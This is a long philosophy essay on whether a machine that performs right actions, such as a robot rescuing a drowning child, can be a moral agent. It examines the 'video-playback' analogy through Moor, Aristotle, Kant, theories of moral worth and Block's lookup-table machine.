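# Can a machine act morally without being a moral agent? The video-playback argument

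## What is a moral agent, and what does the playback argument claim?

A moral agent is a being to whom we can attribute morally right or wrong actions, and who can deserve praise or blame for them. An ordinary adult is the usual example. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, or whose interests count morally. Most people are both. A baby is only a moral patient, because others can wrong it but it makes no sense to blame it for something like crying at night.

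Philosophers have mostly set strict conditions for moral agency. On what Brey (2014) calls the standard conception, only adult, rational human beings qualify, because only they can reason morally, and people expect moral behaviour only from them. This excludes young children, animals, and adults who cannot tell right from wrong. It also excludes inanimate objects, which would seem to include machines.

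Researchers in machine ethics are trying to build machines that behave well. The field's main concern, according to *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), is how to design a machine that could act ethically without someone controlling it. If that effort succeeds, some machines will do what a good person would do. It is much less clear that any of them will be moral agents, and the playback argument gives one reason for that doubt.

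### A robot at the pool

Suppose a robot is standing beside a swimming pool when a child slips under the water. Its cameras detect this, and it rolls to the edge, reaches down and lifts the child out alive. If a lifeguard had done this, the parents would thank him, and he would deserve their thanks.

The roboticist Alan Winfield (2025) gives a similar but more everyday example. If you see someone about to walk into a hole in the pavement, you will most likely intervene. Winfield points out that you do so partly because you are a good person and partly because you have the cognitive machinery to predict what is about to happen. Until 2014 he thought a robot that chose its actions on ethical rules was impossible, but he has since built and tested one. It is fairly easy to see how a robot could have the machinery for prediction, but the playback argument is about the other part, being a good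 person.

Did the pool robot act morally? The phrase runs two questions together:

- Was the deed right?
- Does the doer deserve credit for it?

With people the answers usually agree, so one phrase does for both. They can still come apart. A lifeguard who dives in at once and arrives too late deserves credit for a rescue that failed. A sleepwalker who blunders into a life ring and knocks it within the child's reach has done the child an enormous good and deserves no credit whatever. (Motive can also separate them, as in Kant's distinction between acting in line with duty and acting from duty.)

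When the pool robot pulled the child out, it did what anyone standing there morally should have done. But this doesn't settle whether the robot is a moral agent. It would already have to be one for the rescue to be right as its own act.

### The argument, step by step

Load a film of a lifeguard saving a child and press play. A good deed appears on the screen, and nobody praises the player. Defenders of the playback argument hold that the pool robot is in the same position. Written out, the argument goes like this:

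1. A video player that shows a good deed has no values of its own.
2. A machine that reproduces actions which people call moral is like the player in the respect that matters: the values behind those actions belong to somebody else.
3. Nothing that lacks values of its own is a moral agent.
4. So what the machine does may be morally right, and the machine is still no moral agent.

A system's own values are standards that guide its choices and belong to it rather than only to its makers. Philosophers disagree about what it takes for a standard to belong to a system.

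I take it nobody will fight over premise 1.

Premise 3 often goes unstated, and anyone who thinks competence is enough for agency will reject it. The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which is supported only by an analogy.

Some differences between robot and player do the analogy no harm. The player saves nobody, whereas the robot leaves a living child on the tiles, but the comparison concerns where the values come from, and results have no bearing on that. A more worrying difference is that a player repeats a fixed sequence whatever happens in the room. A robot that went through the motions of a rescue at three o'clock every afternoon, child or no child, would be a video player with arms. The pool robot moves because a child is drowning. Whether this makes some of the values its own, or only makes it a more elaborate device for carrying out its makers' values, is the main point in dispute.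 (A lookup table, a stored list with a ready-made response for every possible history of inputs, is an awkward case in between.)

### Relatives of the argument

The video comparison is best treated as a form of argument rather than one philosopher's thesis. Several published arguments closely resemble it, with important differences.

The closest match to the playback argument is a letter by Justin Holme in Philosophy Now's *Letters*. Holme was answering the writer Joel Marks, who had asked how anyone could deny moral agency to a machine programmed to act exactly as a moral human would. Holme replied that the relevant agent is the programmer. He compared the robot to a passenger on a runaway train that someone diverts, so that it kills one person instead of five. The passenger is present but neither aware of the event nor in control of it, and so deserves neither praise nor blame. Holme says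 this of a robot that is both non-conscious and completely pre-programmed. These conditions are separate, because a robot might feel nothing and still learn a great deal that no programmer put there. The passenger comparison does not settle whether such a robot would be a moral agent.

*Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency* recounts Susan Wolf's example of a "perfect android", which isolates the role of programming. The android appears human in every way, but a programmer stays attached to it and programs its responses from day to day or even moment to moment, so nothing it does is unexpected. It is like a puppet, which, unlike a film, can respond to its surroundings as long as the puppeteer is watching. Anyone who denies that the android is a moral agent therefore accepts that fitting responses are not enough for moral agency, at least when someone else produces them.

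The philosopher Hunyadi, quoted in the essay *Free agents*, makes the point without an analogy, writing that programming ethical principles into a machine yields only "an executor of those specific principles". *Free agents* adds that even if a machine followed the rule "Do not harm any human" perfectly, its behaviour would still rest on the designer's understanding of good and bad. This is premise 2 applied to machines that follow given rules.

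*Can Machines Become Moral?*, published by Big Questions Online, notes that sceptics also like to cite John Searle's Chinese room. In this thought experiment, someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following rule books, well enough that native speakers outside think a fellow speaker is answering. Searle's argument is about whether a machine understands, while the playback argument is about whether it has values. These are separate questions, because a machine might understand what drowning is without having any values of its own about it.

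### A weak reading and a strong one

On the weak reading of the playback argument, a machine can act morally without values of its own, in the sense that it does the right thing but deserves no moral credit for it. On the strong reading, nothing a machine does is moral action.

The four steps above support only the weak reading. To reach the strong one, a defender must add that an action is moral only if it comes from the doer's own values, and that every possible machine is like the video player. The first addition is partly a decision about how to use the word "moral", and the child is rescued whichever way one decides. The second is a very broad claim, and a comparison with video players cannot establish it for machines that are quite unlike them, so its supporters need another reason. Philosophy Now's *Will Robots Need Their Own Ethics* describes one, the conservative view that robots'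 lack of biological structure excludes them from the moral community however intelligent they become. If that view is true, the support for the second claim comes entirely from it, and the video is only an illustration.

*Free agents* accepts the point about executors but takes the argument no further. It then sketches a machine that would use its own reasoning to revise what it treats as valuable.

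Someone who holds the weak reading can also support building well-behaved machines: they can want a robot at the pool, test it rigorously, and prefer one that rescues children to one that does not. The philosopher James Moor similarly argues in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* that whether robots can ever be moral agents in the full human sense is a speculative topic that "need not be settled for robot ethics to progress". Tolmeijer and colleagues call a system with some ethical theory in it an "ethical machine", a term that lets them avoid taking a position on whether it is a moral agent.

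### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

Moor's essay, from 2009, sorts ethical agents into four kinds, and the scheme helps to show which machines the playback argument is aimed at.

- *Ethical impact agents* have ethical consequences, intended or not. Moor's examples include a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time, and the robotic camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduce the need to exploit children as riders. At the pool, a floating toy robot that a sinking child happens to grab would count.
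- *Implicit ethical agents* have ethical considerations built into their design, typically for safety. Aircraft carry devices that warn the pilot when the ground is near, and a cash machine has to hand out the right amount. There are built-in vices too: a virus can turn a computer into a "spam zombie". A pool robot with a simple reflex to lift out any body that lies still under water belongs here.
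- *Explicit ethical agents* can identify and process ethical information about many kinds of situation, and work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor's instance is fictional: Robby, the robot in the film *Forbidden Planet*, who obeys human commands but cannot kill a human even under orders. A pool robot of this kind could work out which of two struggling swimmers to reach first.
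- *Full ethical agents* make such judgements and also have consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about something). Normal adult humans are the prime example.

Explicit agents now exist outside films, at least in modest forms. Tolmeijer and colleagues collected 49 papers describing 48 machines, all of them explicitly sensitive to ethical variables. Some existed only as designs, however, and being sensitive to ethical variables is less demanding than resolving conflicts between principles. According to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), some people in the field want implicit agents, some explicit and some full.

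A defender of the playback argument can grant that machines belong to the first two kinds. The disagreement is over explicit agents. Moor thinks they act *from* ethics and not merely according to it, because they hold general principles and interpret them to fit the case. Hunyadi would call the same machine an executor. On Hunyadi's account, an action gets its morality from its "grounds", the whole process leading up to the decision, and principles that a programmer has installed do not supply them.

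Moor's scheme cannot settle this, because its labels classify machines by what they contain without establishing how much of it a machine needs to be an agent. Tolmeijer and colleagues object that Moor never defines a moral agent, and that an autopilot, their example of an implicit ethical agent, may not be an agent at all.

### The standard view and the functionalist view

On the standard view, moral agency requires inner states such as intentions, understanding or consciousness. Functionalists hold instead that it depends on what a system can do, regardless of what the system is made of or feels.

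Kenneth Himma, whom Tolmeijer and colleagues quote, states the standard view clearly. An agent is something that can have intentional mental states capable of producing actions. A moral agent can also choose freely, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand and apply moral rules correctly in paradigm cases. A drowning child is a clear paradigm case, and the pool robot applies the rule correctly, but that doesn't show that it understands the rule. Himma also holds that moral agents must be conscious. Functionalists want criteria that don't require finding out whether the agent has a mind. Floridi and Sanders offer a well-known account of this kind, which separates being accountable for an act from being responsible for it.

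Moor reserves full ethical agency for beings with consciousness and free will, but he doubts that doing ethics requires either. A chess program lacks consciousness, he says, but it plays chess well because it receives the right information about the game and processes it well. He asks why ethics should be different.

A fairly good reply to this is that playing chess well consists entirely of making good moves, so a program that makes them has done everything there is to do. The playback argument disputes that ethics consists entirely of doing the right thing. The chess comparison shows that a machine could be very good at doing the right thing, but it gives no reason to think the machine would deserve credit.

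We also can't conclude that such a machine has values just because people naturally talk as if it did. Moor recommends what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. For example, saying "The robot wants to save the child" helps us predict what the robot will do next. But Moor applies the same stance to a word processor, which "believes" that we should spell a word differently, and he says that one can adopt the stance without thinking the computer really believes anything.

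The playback argument has to prove different things under the two views. If having values means having certain conscious inner states, then premise 2 is true of any machine without those states, however cleverly it responds, and the argument becomes one about consciousness. A functionalist can also accept premise 3, but will take "values of its own" to describe how a system works, meaning which standards guide its choices and whether they still do when circumstances change. Premise 2 then has to be checked for each machine, and it could be true of a video player but false of the robot at the pool.

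## Why might doing the right thing not be enough?

The playback argument depends on a distinction between doing the right thing and deserving credit for it. Aristotle described this distinction in the fourth century BC, and Kant described a version of it in the eighteenth century. Both were writing about people, so applying it to a robot may require extra premises.

### Aristotle on writing grammatically

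The best-known early example is in Book II, chapter 4 of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he tries to solve a puzzle raised by his claim that people become just by doing just acts. Someone who does just acts would seem to be just already, in the same way that someone who writes grammatically must already know grammar.

Aristotle replies that this isn't true even of grammar. A person can write a correct sentence by chance, or because someone else tells him what to write. He counts as a grammarian only when he writes it from his own knowledge of grammar.

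The sleepwalker who knocks a life ring towards a drowning child does something good by chance. The pool robot doesn't rescue the child by chance, so a defender of the playback argument has to say that it acts at someone else's prompting. Its makers decided beforehand what to do about drowning children, and the robot carries out their decision. This is roughly what Hunyadi means by an "executor" of principles.

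But the grammar example alone wouldn't exclude many machines. A grammar checker contains rules and applies them, without prompting, to sentences its programmers never saw. Someone who denies that this is knowledge of grammar needs a further reason.

Aristotle does ask for more in the case of virtue, because he thinks that virtues differ from skills. What matters in a skill is the product, and a well-made shoe is a good shoe whatever was going on in the shoemaker's head. But a person acts justly only if he meets three conditions:

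- He knows what he is doing.
- He chooses the act, and chooses it for its own sake.
- He acts from a firm and stable character.

Aristotle adds that knowledge counts for little here and the other two conditions count for everything.

This helps explain why Moor's chess program is a poor model for ethics. In *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, Sison and Redín (2021) argue that the goal of chess is external to the player and limited to chess, whereas the moral good is inseparable from the agent and covers all of the agent's conduct.

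The pool robot registers that a child is under the water, which might count as a thin sort of knowledge, and it is probably steadier than most lifeguards. The middle condition is the doubtful one. The robot's software ranks lifting the child above every other available movement, but a defender of the playback argument will say that ranking an act highest is not the same as choosing it for its own sake.

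### Kant's shopkeeper and the turnspit

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same fixed price, so a child pays no more than anyone else. But a reputation for honesty is also good for business, and Kant says that the fair prices alone don't show that the shopkeeper acted from duty. He may deserve no moral credit even though he did what duty requires.

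The shopkeeper example only partly fits the pool robot. Both lack a good motive, but the shopkeeper has a selfish one, which is to protect profits. The robot has no motives at all, though its manufacturer may want to make a profit.

Sison and Redín illustrate this difference with a millionaire politician who gives alms, either out of goodness of heart or for the photographs. It makes sense to ask which, because he could have done it for either reason. A cash machine that pays out the correct sum behaves consistently with honesty, but they see no sense in asking whether it acts *from* honesty, since it cannot act outside its algorithm. They would call it reliable. If they are right, the shopkeeper shows that good conduct can have a poor motive, but we need another argument to show that a machine has no motives.

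Kant's remark about the turnspit looks like such an argument. A clockwork turnspit rotates meat over a fire and keeps turning by itself once someone has wound it up. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant rejects the idea that people act freely as long as the causes of their actions lie inside them, in their own thoughts and desires. That kind of freedom, he says, would be no better than a turnspit's. The pool robot also runs without anyone steering it, but on Kant's view that doesn't make it free.

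However, Kant's turnspit comparison was about people. If natural causes determine everything a lifeguard does, then he is a turnspit too, wound up by his genes and upbringing. Kant avoids this result by holding that people have a kind of freedom that natural causes do not determine. Many philosophers today reject that idea and think that an action can be free even if it has a complete natural explanation. If they use the turnspit comparison against machines, they must explain why being shaped by engineers rules out freedom when being shaped by genes and upbringing does not.

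### Moral worth

Philosophers now usually discuss these cases under the heading of moral worth, which is the credit an agent deserves for a right action because of the reasons for which the agent did it. Nomy Arpaly, in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), and Julia Markovits, in *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2010), give similar accounts. Both rely on a distinction between two kinds of reasons:

- Some reasons make an action right. Diving into the pool is right because the child will otherwise drown.
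- An agent's motivating reasons are the considerations that actually lead the agent to act.

An action has moral worth when the agent's reasons for doing it match the reasons that make it right. A lifeguard who dives in because a child is drowning deserves moral credit. If he dives in because he has recognised the child's rich father, he still does the right thing but deserves no moral credit for it.

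Arpaly's account, unlike Kant's, doesn't require the agent to think about duty. Her main example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while sincerely believing that he ought to turn him in. On Arpaly's reading, Huck has come to see Jim as a person, and helping Jim is right because he is a person. So Huck deserves credit for helping him, even though he believes it is wrong.

If Huck can deserve credit without having the right moral principles, then a machine's lack of explicit ethical principles doesn't rule out its deserving credit either. The account also lets us distinguish between machines that behave identically. Suppose a company builds a pool robot to protect the filters by lifting out anything over ten kilograms that sinks, and one day it lifts out a child. A second robot lifts out a child because its software detects the signs of drowning. Only the second robot responds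 to a feature that has to do with why the rescue is right.

The second robot therefore comes closer to moral worth, but whether it gets there depends on what a motivating reason is. If it is just the information that produces the action, the robot has one, and it is the right one. If a motivating reason has to be something the agent cares about or treats as counting in favour of acting, then we have only found a detector connected to a motor. The theory of moral worth doesn't settle this, because its examples are people, and people who act on a fact about a drowning child normally also care about it. (Reasons-responsiveness, which is about whether a system would act differently if the reasons were different, is a further matter.)

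### Weapons and the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, take the stricter view of motivating reasons and use it against autonomous weapons. Their first objection to these weapons is that no set of rules captures morality, so a machine following rules will lack the judgement that moral decisions need. This objection would lose its force if machines turned out to decide well. Their second objection, as *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* summarises it, is that deploying these weapons would be impermissible even if their moral decisions were as good as ours, because they cannot act for the right reasons in matters of life and death.

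Purves and colleagues support this with two imaginary soldiers. One is a sociopath who is unmoved by moral reasons. The other is a racist who fights in a just war out of hatred for the enemy's ethnic group. Even if both soldiers kill only legitimate targets, we would be uneasy about sending them to fight, and Purves and colleagues think we should be uneasy about the machine for a similar reason. On the accounts of reasons they consider, acting for a reason requires either a belief-like attitude about what counts as a reason or the ability to hold a consideration in mind, and they argue that artificial intelligence has neither. They note that the objection can also be put in Markovits's terms, as the claim that autonomous weapons cannot perform morally worthy actions.

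Like the shopkeeper, the racist soldier does the right thing for the wrong reason, though his motive is much worse. A machine has no motives, so the sociopath is a better comparison. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) uses this difference to argue that, because real soldiers often fall short of the ideal, weapons incapable of acting for the wrong reason are morally preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. This seems a reasonable reply if we are choosing whether to deploy the weapon or the racist, but it doesn't show that the weapon deserves credit for its restraint.

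Purves and colleagues admit that other considerations can outweigh their objection, for instance if autonomous weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers do. They also accept the awkward consequence that a landmine able to tell soldiers from civilians would face an objection that an ordinary mine does not, because only the first chooses whom to kill. They can still prefer the discriminating mine overall, since it would spare civilians. But it is odd that giving a mine this ability should create a new moral objection to it. Similarly, hardly anyone would leave a pool unguarded just because the available robot rescues children for no reason of its own.

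A larger difference is that Purves and colleagues think acting rightly requires the right intention, whereas Arpaly and Markovits, who hold the ordinary theory of moral worth, think someone can do the right thing for a bad reason. If acting rightly did require the right intention in general, the pool robot's rescue would not be a right action. This would supply one of the steps missing from the strong reading of the playback argument, on which nothing a machine does is moral action. But the requirement is hard to believe about rescues. The lifeguard who wanted the rich father's gratitude still did what he should have when he pulled the child out.

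### Behaving virtuously without being virtuous

The philosophers Mihaela Constantinescu and Roger Crisp reach the more moderate conclusion that robots can behave virtuously but cannot be virtuous, at least with current and near-future technology. They rely on Crisp's distinction between a virtuous action, which is what a virtuous person would do in the circumstances, and acting *virtuously*, which means doing it for the right reasons and from a firm disposition to do such things.

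Constantinescu and Crisp imagine a child in the path of a vehicle. A person might push the child clear, or a stone might roll down a hillside and do the same. They place a robot somewhere between the person and the stone, and closer to the person if it works out what to do from a broad aim, such as protecting children, instead of following one narrow rule. This is a sensible way to treat the pool robot, too. It does far more than a stone, but this doesn't yet show that it does everything a lifeguard does.

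They think virtue requires the right reasons and feelings as well as the right action, but they set feelings aside for the sake of argument. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* quotes their account of the right reasons, which a virtuous person has "integrated or embedded in their way of being". Such a person doesn't check each time whether there is good reason to help, because she is already motivated by those reasons. A self-controlled person might do the same deed while fighting the urge to walk away, and Aristotelians give him less credit for it.

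The details of Constantinescu and Crisp's case are somewhat puzzling. They allow that machines may already, or may soon, satisfy Aristotle's first two conditions, including choosing an act for its own sake, but say that machines fail the third, which demands a firm character. A robot running the same software every day is firm in the sense that it doesn't waver, but Constantinescu and Crisp mean a character that shows itself across a whole life. The pool robot has no life away from the pool, so it clearly fails this test. A machine that worked in many settings would not fail it so obviously.

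They then argue that a machine doesn't act for the right reasons because it reaches its decisions by mathematical calculation over training data. This is hard to reconcile with what they allowed earlier. It also doesn't establish their conclusion, because a description of a lifeguard's neurons wouldn't mention compassion either, and we don't conclude that he has none. If calculation differs from neural activity in this respect, they need a separate argument to show it.

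A better argument concerns practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation calls for. Aristotle thought people acquire this through experience, not by memorising rules. Constantinescu and Crisp argue that there is no fixed body of ethical truths from which a machine could learn it. This would explain why a machine that usually behaves well might behave badly in an unfamiliar case. But the argument is about how well the machine will do, so it wouldn't apply to a machine that did well anyway. The playback argument needs an objection that still applies when the machine does everything right.

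*Driving phronesis* comes closer to giving a reason by pointing out that what a machine does may give us no evidence of *why* it did it. The same is true of a single good deed by a stranger, but we can usually assume the stranger had some reason of his own.

Another option is to stop judging machines by human virtues. *Virtues for AI* instead proposes "artificial virtues", meant to describe excellent dispositions in systems whose structure and capacities are very different from ours. These might be very useful to engineers. Aristotle speaks of the excellence of an eye or a horse, meaning whatever makes it do its work well. In this sense, we could say that the pool robot has an excellent disposition to rescue children, but we wouldn't owe it praise for that, any more than we owe an eye praise for seeing.

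### Whose dilemma is it?

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Robert Sparrow (2021) asks us to imagine Adam, whose father Zack is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors do everything they can, Zack will probably live another ten years with a reduced quality of life. If they stop, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam loves his father and can't decide. A friend recommends a "moral machine", a phone app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists. Adam follows its advice and sleeps soundly.

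Sparrow compares Adam with two other people who take advice. Brian uses an app to work out the compound interest on a mortgage, and Charles lets an engineer diagnose his car. Both seem sensible, but Adam seems shallow, even if his app is as accurate as a panel of experts.

Sparrow explains the difference using the philosopher Raimond Gaita's idea that ethical dilemmas belong to particular people. Anyone could do Brian's calculation for him and get the same answer, but nobody can relieve Adam of his decision. Adam can ask for advice, but if he later thinks the choice was wrong, the remorse will be his, even if the advice came from a highly rated app.

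Sparrow concludes that machines have no moral authority as advisers. We listen to some people on moral questions because of the lives they have led, which is why the same words can be profound from one person and banal on a tea towel. Machines have no lives of the relevant kind. He also concludes that a machine can't act ethically, because its decisions are not decisions *for it*. They would be decisions for it only if we could make sense of guilt ruining its life, or forgiveness transforming it.

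Suppose two children are drowning and there is time to reach only one. A lifeguard who had to choose might think about the child he didn't save for the rest of his life. The pool robot picks one and then resumes its routine. Sparrow's view implies that the robot never faced a dilemma, although the people who designed it or put it there did, perhaps without noticing.

This is probably the most useful of these arguments for defending the playback argument, because it doesn't depend on the robot making mistakes or on which sensor set off the rescue. The robot can choose the right child every time and still have nothing at stake. But the argument depends heavily on remorse, which raises the question of whether a moral agent must be able to feel. Sparrow thinks we could credit a machine with remorse only if its face and body were expressive enough for us to tell real remorse from fake. He struggles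 to imagine this ever happening, and he suspects that if it did, it would be unclear whether the thing was still a machine. That makes his conclusion rather hard to test, because any counterexample might not count as a machine.

Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, replies by changing the story so that an AI called Hal has spent long enough with Adam to predict most of his choices. Adam is desperate and considers tossing a coin, but he consults Hal instead, because he knew his father best and Hal knows him best. He accepts that the responsibility remains his. Gogoshin thinks we won't criticise Adam in this version, and that seems right. Gogoshin also returns to the tea towel, pointing out that someone could sensibly take a moral message on one to heart while knowing nothing about who put it there.

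In the reply, Gogoshin also questions how much remorse matters. Gogoshin says that most wrongdoing comes from weakness of will, selfishness or inattention rather than hard dilemmas, and that it isn't clear machines would be more prone to these failings than we are. Perhaps a machine could detect what matters morally and be moved by it without any capacity for remorse. If Hal could also follow its own advice, Gogoshin sees no reason to rule out machines like it as future moral agents.

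Hal is a good argument for machine advisers but a poor one for machine agents. Gogoshin grants that Hal need not have values of its own. Its advice reflects what Adam would value, so it is fairly close to a recording of Adam, though far more flexible than a video. If Hal acted perfectly on that advice, it would be carrying out Adam's values perfectly. Gogoshin's more promising suggestion is that human values also come partly from outside, which raises the separate question of when a value supplied by others becomes one's own.

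### Does only the result matter?

One response is that only the outcome matters, and the child is alive. Anthony Beavers offers a more careful version of this view. Herzog (2021), in *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents*, quotes him as defining a moral agent as any agent that "does the right thing morally, however determined". By this definition, both the pool robot and the lifeguard who wanted a reward are moral agents.

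Beavers may not be rejecting premise 3 of the playback argument, that nothing without values of its own is a moral agent. He has a separate category, the "responsible moral agent", for agents that are fully responsible and accountable, and this is much closer to what the playback argument means by a moral agent. So he and his opponent may agree about everything the robot did and deserves, even if only Beavers calls it a moral agent. Parthemore and Whitby (2012) instead use "moral agent" for an agent whom we can appropriately hold responsible. They conclude that producing the right consequences is not enough, because the agent must also have appropriate reasons and use appropriate means.

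Herzog objects that definitions like Beavers's leave out an agent's interior, such as its intentions. Beavers (2011) shares this worry in *Moral machines and the threat of ethical nihilism*, which compares the word "moral" with "thinking". Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Beavers suggests that "moral" could change similarly, as engineers judge machines by their output and lose interest in conscience and intention. If so, it might one day sound silly to deny that the pool robot is moral. People would then need another word for what the lifeguard has, if the robot still lacked it.

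Consequentialists offer a more substantial challenge because they have a theory of why results matter. They hold that the value of an action's consequences explains whether it is right. Machines are well suited to applying this theory. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute points to work by Anderson and colleagues showing how a program can calculate the right action under hedonistic act utilitarianism, which holds that the right action produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. A machine could calculate this more reliably and impartially than we can. If consequentialism is true, the strong reading of the playback argument faces a serious problem, since the robot's rescue is as right as anyone's.

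The weak reading is still defensible, however, and the consequentialist John Stuart Mill accepts the distinction behind it. In *Utilitarianism*, he writes that someone who saves a fellow creature from drowning does what is morally right, whether he acts from duty or in the hope of payment. Mill says that the motive has nothing to do with the morality of the action, but much to do with the worth of the agent. This contradicts the claim that an action is right only if the intention is. It also allows for a machine that always does the right thing but has no worth as an agent.

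A consequentialist who wants to refute the weak reading has to go further than Mill and apply the theory to praise itself. Henry Sidgwick took a step in this direction by arguing that utilitarians should distribute praise according to its usefulness. If being praiseworthy only means being a useful target for praise, a robot without any values could deserve thanks, provided that thanking it led to more rescues. But the same must then hold for people. The parents would owe the lifeguard thanks only because thanking lifeguards leads to more rescues, and they might owe him nothing if he were retiring that afternoon and nobody else would ever hear that they had thanked him.

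## What does a video recording of a moral act lack?

The playback argument works only if a machine resembles a video player in the relevant respect. A film of a rescue differs from a lifeguard in many ways, and some of them are irrelevant. For example, the film is flat, but that isn't why the player deserves no praise. So we need to know which difference explains why the player isn't a moral agent, and whether the pool robot differs from a lifeguard in the same way.

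### Showing a rescue and carrying one out

A video player only depicts a rescue, whereas the pool robot lifts children out of the water. A fairer comparison would be a recording that acts on the world.

Suppose engineers steer a robot by remote control through one rescue, using a dummy in place of a child. They store every command they send to its motors, and from then on the robot repeats those commands with the same timing. This replay robot is as much a recording as the film is, but it has real effects, just as a player piano strikes real strings. If a child goes under exactly where the dummy was, at the right moment, the robot will save the child's life.

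The philosopher Ned Block observes that our ordinary descriptions of behaviour assume a good deal about the mind behind it. The same motions might be throwing if they have one mental cause and a dance to get ants off if they have another. "Rescue" may carry a similar assumption. If rescuing someone involves trying to save them, the replay robot only goes through the movements. Either way, those movements kept the child alive, which a film could not have done.

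### Five things that might be missing

The film and the replay robot lack most of what we would expect to find in a lifeguard:

- *An effect on the world.* The film saves nobody. The replay robot saves the child if the child is in the right place.
- *Sensitivity to circumstances.* Neither has any, because each repeats a fixed sequence.
- *A goal.* In a minimal sense, a system has a goal if it keeps working towards some result and changes what it does when it isn't getting there. A thermostat has a goal in this sense. The film and the replay robot don't, since neither can register that anything has gone wrong.
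- *An understanding of what is at stake.* A lifeguard knows that the child may die. Nothing in the replay robot even represents the child.
- *Values.* A lifeguard thinks that the child's life is worth saving. The film and the replay robot have no standards by which one outcome is better than another.

The film's lack of effect can't be what matters, since the lifeguard who arrives too late still deserves credit. Véliz (2021) makes a related point in *Moral zombies* about hurricanes, which do great harm although nobody would call them agents. So saving a real child brings the pool robot no closer to moral agency than the film is.

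Defenders of the playback argument think the important thing a recording lacks is values. Véliz agrees that algorithms have no values of their own. She imagines a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy groceries, and says that the person's struggle is an instruction for the robot and not a *reason*, because a reason has to matter to whoever acts on it. Engineers can reprogram such a robot but can't persuade it. Her robot notices people and responds to them, though, so her claim goes much further than the video player example can support. She defends it mainly by arguing that anything without feelings cannot value, which is a separate issue.

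The video player lacks all five things, so it doesn't show which of them matters. Someone could just as well say that it isn't a moral agent because it is insensitive to what happens in front of it. The argument would then fail against the pool robot, which moves only because a child is drowning. To show that values are what matters, a defender needs an example of something that is sensitive to circumstances but obviously has no values.

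### A metre to the left

The replay robot rolls three metres, reaches down, closes its gripper and lifts. If the child goes under a metre to the left of where the dummy was, the gripper closes on water. The robot still raises the empty gripper, lowers it gently to the tiles and rolls back to its place while the child drowns.

To tell whether someone acted because of a certain fact, we usually ask what they would have done if the fact had been different. If the child had been on the left, a lifeguard would have gone left, but the replay robot would have done exactly what it did before. The robot has no reasons-responsiveness, so it saved the first child by luck, much as the sleepwalker did.

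The engineers could try to fix this by recording a second rescue, a metre to the left, and adding a camera that selects which recording to play. The robot would still fail if a child went under somewhere else, or drifted after the robot had started moving. The engineers could then add more recordings and let the robot switch between them at every moment. If they stored a movement for every possible course of events, they would have built a lookup table.

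### Block's machine

The best-known machine of this kind comes from Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which argues against a definition of intelligence based on the Turing test. In that test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Under Block's improved version of the definition, a system is intelligent in conversation if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

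Block then describes a machine that fits the definition. A large team lists every conversation that someone could type in an hour and in which at least one side makes sense. To keep the replies convincing, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge types a third sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It repeats this until the hour is up, so it always has a sensible reply without working anything out.

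Block thinks the same trick would work for a whole robot. We could round off our sensory input to a fine enough grain without changing how we behave. Creatures whose eyes produced pictures made of black and white dots, like those in a newspaper, could still be intelligent. The number of such pictures is finite, and so is the number of sequences of them in a given time. In principle, programmers could list every sequence and write down what the robot should do after each.

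Suppose the robot's camera divides the pool into nine squares and reports either which one the child is in or that no child is visible. That makes 10 possible observations. If a rescue takes 20 steps, with one observation and one movement at each, the list would have 10²⁰ entries, one for each possible history. A single recording consists of 20 movements and fits only one of those histories.

The table needs a movement for every history the robot might have seen so far. It can't rely on the latest observation alone, because an empty picture at step 8 calls for one movement if the pool has been empty all along and another if there was a child in the middle square at step 7. So there must be 10 entries for the first step, 100 for the second, and so on:

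10 + 10² + 10³ + … + 10²⁰ = (10²¹ − 10) / 9 ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁰

A programmer who wrote one entry every second would need about 3.5 trillion years to finish. Nine squares is also a very crude picture of a pool, and if the camera could make 20 different observations instead of 10, the table would be about a million times longer.

In this total, histories with the same beginning share their early entries, as they do in the more compact version of Block's machine, which Block describes as a branching tree. Writing out each history separately would take 2 × 10²¹ movements.

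Block's conversation machine is far larger. Block starts from an estimate of about 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word English sentences and arbitrarily supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 such sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block suggests some ways to shrink the machine, such as limiting the conversation to the 850 words of Basic English, but mostly replies that the size doesn't matter. A definition is supposed to hold in every possible case, so a merely possible machine is enough to refute it.

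That is a good reply to a definition. A defender of the playback argument can use the table in the same way against someone who says that being a moral agent just consists in behaving well whatever happens. But the table doesn't help much with real robots. Nobody could build it, so any robot that copes with a real pool must produce its movements in some other way.

### Whose good deeds are they?

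Block concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that all the intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and put it on the list. Block compares this with a man who seems to play brilliantly against two grandmasters at once because he copies each one's moves against the other, so that the grandmasters are really playing each other.

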